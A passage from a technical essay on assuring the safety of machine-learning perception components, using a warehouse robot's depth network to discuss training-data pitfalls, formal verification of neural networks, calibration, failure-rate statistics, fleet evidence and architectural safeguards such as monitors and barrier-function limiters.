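|---|---|---|---|
| Collect images | The team records only day shifts | The network never learns night lighting | Count images by hour |
| Attach distances | The clocks disagree by 0.1 seconds | Labels are wrong by 15 centimetres | Drive towards a target at a known position |
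| Divide the data | Neighbouring frames end up in both sets | The test score is too good | Divide by site or day |
| Train the network | Common scenes outweigh rare ones | Distances to crouching people are wrong | Report errors for each scenario |
| Choose a version | The team picks the luckiest candidate | The test score is too good | Use fresh verification data |

### Why good data do not guarantee good behaviour

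Even after these checks, TR 5469 warns that nothing guarantees the training process will encode the intended behaviour for each risk. One reason is that training minimizes average error. Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled training images include ten of crouching people. A change to the parameters reduces the error in estimated distance by two centimetres on each of the other 990 images and increases it by 1.5 metres on each of the ten. The total error falls by 4.8 metres (19.8 minus 15), so training favours the change even though it makes the network worse at locating crouching people.

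Giving rare scenes more weight reduces this problem but does not determine what the network does between its training examples. The three-neuron network described earlier was right at every whole metre and badly wrong at 1.5 metres. A depth network may also learn to use a pattern that holds only in the training data. If everyone who stood close to the robot during recording stood on a yellow line, the network may use the line to estimate distance. Rueß and Burton call the ability of such networks to generalize from given data points largely unpredictable.

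Developers can use several techniques to make problems less likely, but they still have to check the resulting network's behaviour. Regularization penalizes large parameter values during training, and dropout switches off random parts of the network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. TR 5469 also recommends choosing the smaller of two models if both meet the other objectives, because large models can be excessively sensitive.

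### Proving a property of a finished network

Formal verification checks the network directly. An engineer states a property of the form "for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y", and a program called a verifier tries to prove it. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, or run out of time.

The earlier three-neuron network, y = r + 4a − 8b + 4c, is small enough to follow by hand. Its output y should stay below 2 whenever the reading r is below 2. For r between 0 and 2, a (the part of r above 1) lies between 0 and 1, b (the part above 1.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, and c is zero. Bounding each term separately puts y between −4 and 6. That range is too wide to show whether y stays below 2, because it combines values of a and b that can't occur at the same reading.

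The verifier therefore splits the range in half. For r between 0 and 1, all three neurons are zero, y equals r, and the property holds. For r between 1 and 2, the bounds are −3 and 6, which still don't settle whether the property holds. The verifier then evaluates the midpoint of that half, r = 1.5, and gets y = 3.5, a counterexample it found without relying on a lucky choice of test cases.

This method is called branch and bound. Practical verifiers calculate much tighter bounds, but they still have to split the problem when the bounds are inconclusive. As with the stricter coverage measure, each neuron can double the number of cases. Good bounds let the verifier rule out most of these cases at once, although how well this works depends on the network.

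### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft whether to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice. Engineers can write properties for it in physical terms, such as that the network must never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

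Researchers published ten such properties in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 cases in total. The original verification took from seconds to days per case, and some cases never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool 116 seconds per case. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

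A quarter of the cases were violations. A counterexample gives the engineers an exact situation to examine, which they might never have reached by testing. It does not mean that the aircraft would collide, since better advice may follow the bad advice a second later. The 139 proofs also concern only single pieces of advice, so they do not establish that a whole encounter ends safely.

The competition also included much larger networks. Its overall winner solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. But nearly a third of the cases came from one benchmark with very small networks. The table gives the best result on some of the other benchmarks.

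| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

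Formal verification is no longer limited to toy networks. The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. But the percentage of cases solved in a benchmark doesn't predict how a developer's own network would fare, because the organizers chose how hard to make the benchmark. For the photograph benchmark, they removed the cases that a simple method could prove. The best tool solved 63% of another benchmark, whose organizers favoured cases that a leading tool had solved slowly or not at all.

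### What a proof about images covers

For images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given test image. The engineer sets the maximum difference, for example two of the 255 brightness steps at every pixel. The largest difference for which the property holds is the image's safe radius. TR 5469 lists evaluation of this radius among the measures for high-level requirements.

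Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks on 10,000 small photographs with this limit of two steps. The narrower network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that its answers were correct and stable for 66.0%. The wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove correct and stable answers for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14%, compared with 7% for the narrower network. A developer who needs proofs may therefore have to accept a less accurate network. With a limit of eight steps, the narrower design classified only 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove correct and stable answers for 35.5%.

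Local robustness is a limited guarantee for the warehouse robot. Each proof covers only images very close to one picture, so it won't cover tomorrow's pictures of a different worker. The changes it covers also aren't the ones that happen in a warehouse. One benchmark moves a simulated camera to make the changes more realistic, but by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering the 15 centimetres the robot travels between two images would take 7,500 such proofs, for one scene and one direction of travel.

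Hawkins tests a stop-sign detector in artificial haze, a change that drivers would recognize. A combination of tests and formal verification shows that the detector keeps the required precision up to level 0.5 on the haze scale. The goal, however, was for the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver. To tell whether the result meets that goal, somebody has to find out what visibility in metres a haze level of 0.5 represents, and how well drivers see stop signs at that visibility.

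The benchmark in the table that uses generated images is the closest to the robot's depth network. One network takes a chosen distance and four inputs for the surroundings and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers can treat the two as a single network with five inputs and check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, which is the kind of requirement the robot's team wants to prove. The best tools solved 20 cases and found violations in 12 of them. A proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it does not cover glass doors if that network never generates them.

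### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain bugs too. Eight of the thirteen in the competition returned at least one result that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner returned one such result, two others returned 94 and 58, and an early version of a new tool returned 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in its output. The runner-up returned none, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool.

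An engineer also has to check what "proved" means for each tool. One tool in the competition reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the real processor. For a safety claim, it would be wise to prove the property with some margin and run two unrelated tools. The competition's organizers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

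### Explanation methods

Explanation methods can suggest where to look when nobody has thought of a property to prove. The most common kind, a heat map, marks the pixels that most influenced an output. Some methods produce the map by computing how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and others by covering parts of the image in turn and recording the effect.

If the heat map for a person at two metres highlights the area around the feet, the network may be estimating distance from where the feet meet the floor. An engineer would then expect the network to fail when a pallet hides the feet, and can test that. This is a good use of an explanation because the evidence comes from the test, and the heat map only suggested what to test.

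Explanations are weak as direct evidence of safety. In the three-neuron network, for example, the complete explanation at any reading is a single number, the slope. At 0.5 metres and at 3 metres the slope is 1, so the output follows the reading as it should. At 1.75 metres the slope is −3, so the output grows as the person comes nearer. The slope there makes the fault obvious, but a team that explained only the readings it had tested would miss it. TR 5469 similarly states that, in deep networks, an explanation drawn from the middle layers is insufficient because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it.

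A team can measure how often its heat maps are misleading by covering the marked pixels and checking whether the network's distance estimate changes. If the estimate hardly changes in 30 of 200 images, the method has failed on 15% of them. This check is imperfect because the covered images are unlike any the network was trained on.

### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate is derived from the model itself and indicates how far to trust an output. Many classifiers produce a confidence score by default. Developers can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. TR 5469 warns that such scores need careful calibration and that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong outputs with high confidence. For instance, several networks trained on the same faulty labels for glass doors will probably agree on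 the wrong distance.

A confidence score is calibrated if outputs with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The usual measure sorts N outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of outputs in group g. A low value is reassuring only on average. Suppose a network gives 99% confidence on 10,000 images and is wrong on 100 of them, which is perfect calibration. If all 100 errors fall among the 200 images with glare, the network is wrong half the time in glare and still reports 99%. The team has to measure calibration separately for each hazardous scenario, and that brings it back to the data questions.

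Two of the verification tools in the competition can use conformal prediction, which gives a firmer statement. The team runs the finished depth network on, say, 999 fresh images and sorts the errors by size. If the 990th smallest is 30 centimetres, the error on one further image from the same conditions will be at most 30 centimetres with a probability of at least 99%. This holds regardless of how the network works internally. But the probability is again an average over conditions, and the guarantee no longer holds once the lamps change. To show that the probability of a larger error is at most one in ten million, the team would need at least 9,999,999 images, and neighbouring frames would not count as separate images.

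### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how much an image differs from the training data. Simple limits on each input, such as a minimum brightness, are unlikely to find gaps in data with so many dimensions, so developers apply statistical methods to the whole image. These methods may still miss the tiny, calculated changes that can make a network produce the wrong output.

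Developers can describe such a detector by the share of unfamiliar images it catches and the share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. At ten images a second, a hypothetical detector with rates of 95% and 5% would give the robot 1,800 false alarms an hour if every image were familiar. To cut that to one an hour, the team would have to make the detector much less sensitive, and it would then miss more unfamiliar images.

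The larger difficulty is that unfamiliar and wrong are different things. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the network is wrong on 20 of them. It is also wrong on 30 of the 9,900 familiar images. The detector flags 19 of the 20 errors on unfamiliar images but, if its false alarms are unrelated to the network's mistakes, only one or two of the other 30. It therefore catches about 41% of all the errors, at the price of 590 alarms. A safety argument that used the figure of 95% would be badly wrong. The rate that matters is the share of dangerous errors caught, and it has to come from images on which the network actually fails. (Whether such a detector can serve as a protective layer also depends on what the robot does after an alarm.)

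### When a model could count as Class I

In theory, TR 5469 allows a model to move to Class I, where the existing standards are enough, if people can explain its behaviour completely. Ten properties of ACAS Xu would not meet this condition even if they all held, because they leave most of the networks' advice unspecified. The simple controllers in the competition come closer, because the verifiers check their safety conditions over the whole bounded range of possible states. But such a proof also depends on correct models of the equipment.

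A reasonable test would be whether engineers can state the required output for every permitted input and show that the model produces it. The fitted line for stopping distance passes this test. A small network with a few physical inputs might pass if a verifier covered the whole input range and the engineers had written down everything the network must do. The evidence on images does not suggest that the robot's depth network could pass soon.

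Another, more modest way to reach Class I is to extract knowledge from the model and rewrite it as ordinary software. TR 5469 mentions that this is sometimes possible. A plot of the three-neuron network would show that, apart from the bump, it returns the reading it was given. The engineer could then replace the network with a single rule that stops the robot when the reading is below two metres.

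## How much testing and operation can show

Few networks are small enough for engineers to rewrite as a rule or verify over their whole input range. For the others, the most direct evidence comes from running the finished system in realistic conditions and counting its failures, but the number of runs required makes this difficult.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the warehouse robot misses a person with the same unknown probability p in every encounter, and no encounter influences another. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

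(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n encounters would have no misses less than 5% of the time. A test with no misses therefore bounds the miss rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound for 99% confidence is 4.6/n. If the test has one miss, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n.

If the team records 100,000 independent encounters without a miss, the miss rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At ten encounters an hour, collecting this record takes one robot 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of nonstop running. The result still allows up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, 300 times the target of 10⁻⁶.

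The robot may still be good enough, because the test was too short to tell. A network that misses one person in 100,000, a hundred times the target rate, has a 37% chance of passing the test. To support the target, the team needs 30 million encounters without a miss. If the other parts use up three tenths of the target failure rate, as in the earlier fault tree, the network alone needs about 43 million. These test sizes follow the method in TR 5469 (reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards), which bases the size of a perception test on the target failure rate and a confidence interval.

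The same calculation gives the failure-free hours for the upper limit of each SIL.

| Limit, dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

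According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly for software validation at SIL 4, where it is least practical. Part 7 of the standard states that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Whether a trained model has a failure rate

All this assumes that a network has a failure rate, although IEC 61508 would class its mistakes as systematic and assign them no rate. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for giving networks a failure rate. They treat a control system as a black box whose SIL depends on the consequences of failure, so an AI system in a safety function gets its SIL in the same way as any other system and on the same scale. The assessment changes because the model behaves statistically, and developers therefore assign it part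 of the budget for random dangerous failures.

Their example is a rule that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. It learns the average and spread of each group from samples. At SIL 1, a function may fail on up to one demand in ten, so they allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's share:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

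Here α is the chance of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with pessimistic values for the average and the spread, and γ is the chance that a true value is worse than the pessimistic value used for it.

The method depends on knowing that the numbers follow a normal distribution, which Braband and Schäbe concede is an academic assumption. At SIL 4, where the total allowed error rate is 10⁻⁴, a small departure from normality would be enough to invalidate the claim. If one "left" object in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that the rule always misclassifies, the error rate is ten times the allowed rate. A training sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such object.

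Khlaaf's objection to FMEA, that a model's failures are systematic, applies here too. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf adds that measuring software by random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover design problems. The usual answer, as with the robot, is that the inputs vary. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, already described ordinary programs in this way. For trained models, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability as

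p = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

This makes the rate meaningful, but only for a network in a particular warehouse. The same network has a different rate wherever the inputs have different probabilities. Khlaaf is still right that engineers can't tell from a rate what to fix, and the table supports her point about feasibility at the higher SILs.

### Correlated images

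A developer might hope to reach 30 million by counting images instead of encounters. If each encounter lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, 100,000 encounters yield 3 million images. If these images are treated as independent, they would bound the miss rate at one image in a million.

The images are not independent, since a network that misjudges one image will probably misjudge the next. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough effective sample size for n images in groups of m:

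n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if images in a group fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.9, the 3 million images provide as much information as about 111,000 independent images, which is only slightly more than the number of encounters.

The encounters may also be correlated. If 200 workers each meet the robot 500 times, even a correlation of ρ = 0.05 makes the 100,000 encounters equivalent to only about 3,850 independent ones. The bound then rises to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and the robot could exceed its target by a factor of about 7,800. The team cannot estimate the correlation between misses from a test that had none, so it has to assume a value.

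Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons why failures cluster. Inputs follow a path, and once the path enters a region where the software fails, it may stay there for a while. For the robot, that region could be one badly lit aisle. They also calculate how doubts about independence affect a reliability claim. Assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can end up with even less after a long, successful test. In some cases, a test with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few. This is because a test with no failures can come from a good system or from one that fails in rare, long bursts, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against such bursts.

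### From an aircraft's safety target to a miss rate

Pai shows how much a requirement for a model can depend on independence. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the network and its surrounding software to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a lenient target, because the pilots are still the main protection. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images:

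P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where q is the chance of missing the sign in one image. The target is met exactly at q ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. The result is remarkably undemanding. A network that misses one image in ten would fail in only about 5 of 100,000 approaches.

But if the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, the system would fail in one approach in ten, 500 times the target. The failure rate can be far above the target even if the images are only partly correlated. If the network missed 60% of the images of one sign in a hundred, perhaps because of glare, and about 9.5% of the images of the other signs, it would still miss 10% of images on average. But the system would fail to confirm about 0.67% of signs, 33 times the target.

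Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic, correlated data. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but this is true only under the independence assumption. The glare example meets the requirement for single images but misses the target for the flight. Testing the flight requirement directly would avoid this problem, and 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would support the claim that the system meets it.

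To check the average miss rate of single images, Pai calculates a sample size from

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This gives a requirement of 26,393 independent images for a tolerance ε of 0.012 and a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε. Pai has not yet covered false alarms, and says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### The limits described in 1993

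Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered flight control software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, seeing one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once. The software reads its inputs ten times a second, so the probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs that developers find and fix. In one program, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that pattern continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Trained models are even less suited to this method, because retraining can introduce new mistakes as it removes old ones.

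In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) modelled how confident a person with no prior opinion of a system should be after it runs for t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is one half. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or start with strong beliefs that have some other basis.

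The problem came up again with driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives a zero-failure bound of 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives this as the distance a driverless car would have to cover without a death to prove with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to prove, and that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

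These limits do not rule out every reliability claim. Butler and Finelli called software ultrareliable if it had to fail less than 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which covers SIL 3 and 4 in continuous operation but not the robot's less demanding SIL 2 target. They also made an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their aircraft target needs only about 16 months of testing. At that speed, testing the robot's 30 million encounters would take 35 days, provided a computer could reproduce them faithfully.

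### Starting with some confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with prior confidence without having to specify a complete probability distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for two main figures. One is an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. The other is θ, the confidence before testing that the system meets the goal. (The assessor also names the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible.)

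Many distributions of belief are consistent with these figures, so the method uses the least favourable one. For a clean test, it assumes that a good system only just meets the goal and that a bad one is only just worse than p. The clean runs needed for 95% confidence are then approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's example, with the goal of making the car a hundred times safer than human drivers. With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million.

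For the robot, p is 10⁻⁷ per encounter and the goal might be 10⁻⁹. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets this goal, 7.5 million encounters without a failure are enough, which 100 robots could collect in about ten months. With 50% confidence, the team needs 29.7 million, almost the same as under the zero-failure bound. With 95%, it needs none, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

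The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior belief, which somebody has to justify. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how hard this is. An observer who starts with no opinion of a development method and sees it succeed in all n attempts should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight comparable products that all met the goal, and proving that each one did raises the original problem again. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on simpler safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, which is more promising than basing it on the network.

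A failure can reverse the advantage of prior confidence. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, while an assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred, because a vaguer log can lead to a more favourable verdict. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If it fails once and the log records only "failure", further clean operation can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log records "false alarm", the least favourable belief is that a good monitor would never raise one. Under that belief, this monitor can't be good, and no amount of clean operation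 can restore confidence in it.

Few assessors would hold such an extreme belief, and they can avoid the deadlock by stating a tiny minimum rate for each kind of failure. Still, the result is a good reason to record needless stops and missed people separately in the robot's log.

### Simulation and importance sampling

Simulation makes 30 million encounters affordable and also supplies the true distances. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. Each failure then counts with a weight,

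w = (frequency in the warehouse) / (frequency in the test)

so that the estimate still refers to the warehouse. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person crouching behind glass, the team can simulate only such encounters and give each failure a weight of 1/10,000. After 3,000 runs without a miss, the miss rate in this situation is below 10⁻³, so the situation contributes less than 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate. Ordinary sampling would need 30 million encounters to show as much.

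The weight has to be right, because if people crouch behind glass ten times as often as the team thinks, the contribution is ten times as large. The 3,000 runs also provide no evidence about the other 9,999 encounters in 10,000, so the method saves effort only if failures are concentrated where the team looks. Salako and Muhammad report a similar criticism, that scenario-based testing needs a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk is left.

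The simulator needs evidence of its own. TR 5469 has developers assess whether it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, contains correct code and reproduces real data. For a claim about rare failures, the last of these is the hardest. A real miss either also occurs in the simulation or occurs only in reality, so

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of misses that the simulator overlooks

Suppose the team repeats 10,000 real encounters in the simulator and finds no real miss that the simulation failed to reproduce. The zero-failure bound still allows the last term to be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 3,000 times the permitted miss rate of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Running a billion simulated encounters without a miss would not lower this bound. To claim from simulation that the system meets the target, the team needs a physical argument that the simulator is faithful, such as one based on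 optics and measurements of each camera.

### What Waymo's record shows

A fleet collects its evidence in real operation rather than in a simulator. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*, *Fortune*, November 2026).

The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it supports a much stronger claim about injuries than about deaths. RAND put the US rates for 2015 at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. At those rates, 270 million miles would produce about 210 injuries and three deaths, though these are rough estimates because rates on city streets differ. If 210 injuries were expected, a count as low as 40 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. With only three deaths expected, however, even zero deaths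 would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the cars were safer than average.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted. A count of injury crashes leaves out events like these, even though driving into a closure is hazardous.

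Even if such events did cause injuries, the average would barely change. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 passes a closure and that the cars injure people there at ten times the human rate. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%. That reduction is a strong argument for the cars as a form of transport, but weak evidence for a safety function that has to recognize closures. Evidence for that function would have to count closures instead of miles. For example, 3,000 independent closures handled correctly would bound the failure rate at one in 1,000.

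The crash figure also covers the whole car, including its sensors, software and backup systems, so nobody can derive one network's failure rate from it.

Fleet data are also hard to interpret when the system intervenes. If the robot stops and nobody is hurt, the stop may or may not have been necessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that an assessor must reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, which again requires a model. The operator also exposes people to the system before the evidence is complete. Salako and Muhammad describe a partial solution called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation accumulates.

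### Drift and software updates

Past evidence applies to the conditions in which the operator collected it. Suppose glare occurs in one encounter in 5,000, and the network misses one person in 20,000 in glare and nobody otherwise. Its overall miss rate is 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the target limit, and it has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30 million encounters. If the owner then installs a skylight and glare occurs in one encounter in 50, the miss rate rises to 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, even though the network has not changed.

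Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad software fix can increase unreliability without limit, so a long period of operation without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. The strictest policy is to restart the count of failure-free operation from zero after every update. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from the old version, given a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe. They assumed the old version had driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example.

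| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, partly because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal and has no such confidence in the new one. A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point, because the least favourable explanation for an extremely good record is that the old version was exceptional and the new one is worse. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged car to another city.

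Frequent updates therefore limit what even a large fleet can show. If 1,000 robots run nonstop and the developers retrain the network every month, the robots meet people about 7.3 million times under each version. A month without a dangerous failure puts an upper bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour on that version's rate, which is four times the target, and then the next version replaces it.

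## Moving the risk reduction outside the AI component

Designers can leave the network unproved and base the safety claim on something simpler around it, instead of collecting such evidence for every version. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone. The table lists four such designs, which engineers can combine.

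| Design | Signals in | Decision | Action | Ways of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety function | Readings from its own sensor | Is anything inside the protected zone? | Stop the motor | A part breaks, the sensor overlooks the object, or somebody mutes the function |
| Monitor with a back-up | The AI's inputs, outputs or internal values | Is the AI still working as expected? | Switch to a simple controller, or stop | The alarm is missing, late or false, or the back-up cannot reach a safe state |
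| Limiter | The AI's command and the robot's measured state | Would the command keep the robot in a safe range? | Pass the command on, or replace it with the nearest safe one | The measured state is wrong, or the brakes are weaker than assumed |
| Diverse models with voting | The outputs of several models | Do enough models report a person? | Stop | The models make the same mistake, or the vote discards the one right answer |

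### Conventional functions and monitors

A new ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair provides an example of a conventional claim. According to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), its function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, and then bring the machine to a safe state. Wiley Industry News' *Sonair Introduces Adar One, a Safety-Certified 3D Ultrasonic Sensor for Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which would use up at most 15% of the warehouse robot's target. The sensor also detects obstacles at various heights, so it might cover the worker reaching down from a platform. However, a failure rate of this kind normally covers only broken parts, not how often a working sensor fails to detect somebody.

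If such a sensor can support the whole safety claim, engineers no longer need a failure rate for the network. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) sets out the conditions for this under IEC 61508. Engineers must show that the AI and the safety mechanism are sufficiently independent, and analyse shared causes of failure and the ways one could make the other fail. They can then treat the AI as not safety-related, in effect moving it to usage level C or D, and develop the safety mechanism to the SIL that the AI would have needed.

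A monitor leaves the AI in control until something looks wrong. It can check the input for unfamiliar images, or check the output against a boundary that is either fixed or changes with the situation. Checking the output can also catch mistakes on familiar images. The monitor may itself be a trained model, but developers then have to justify its independence from the model it monitors.

An alarm is useful only while a safe response is still possible. The robot has about 0.6 seconds to spare when it detects someone two metres away, so a monitor that waited for a second of suspicious images would raise the alarm too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every condition a monitor checks. It also lists ways in which monitors fail, including outdated information, wrong thresholds and more alerts than people can handle.

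### The barrier condition for a moving robot

The simplest limiter is a fixed cap on speed. Because this cap is the same whether an aisle is empty or full of people, engineers use barrier functions to set a limit that depends on the robot's state.

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to it, v the robot's speed and u the acceleration that the AI commands, with a negative value for braking. As before, t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The barrier function is the distance left over after a stop:

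h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

The robot is in the safe range while h is at least zero. The barrier condition restricts how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the positive constant α. Far from the obstacle h may fall quickly, but once it reaches zero it may not fall at all. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (t + v/a)u

and the condition becomes an upper limit on the command:

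u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a)

At 1.5 metres per second and two metres from the obstacle, h is 0.95 metres. With α at 1 per second, the upper limit is −0.46 metres per second squared, so the limiter brakes gently even if the AI wants to speed up. With α at 2, the limit is +0.33, and the limiter does not brake yet. When h reaches zero, the limit is −1.25 for either value of α, which is within the 1.5 that the brakes can deliver. (The term vt only reserves room for the reaction time, and a complete proof would also have to model the delay.)

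The limiter forwards any command below the limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that such a filter changes the proposed command as little as the safety condition allows. It also explains why a barrier based on position alone does not work with this condition. If h were just the distance minus a fixed clearance, dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the command u, so the limiter would have nothing to adjust. Including the braking distance in h makes dh/dt depend on u.

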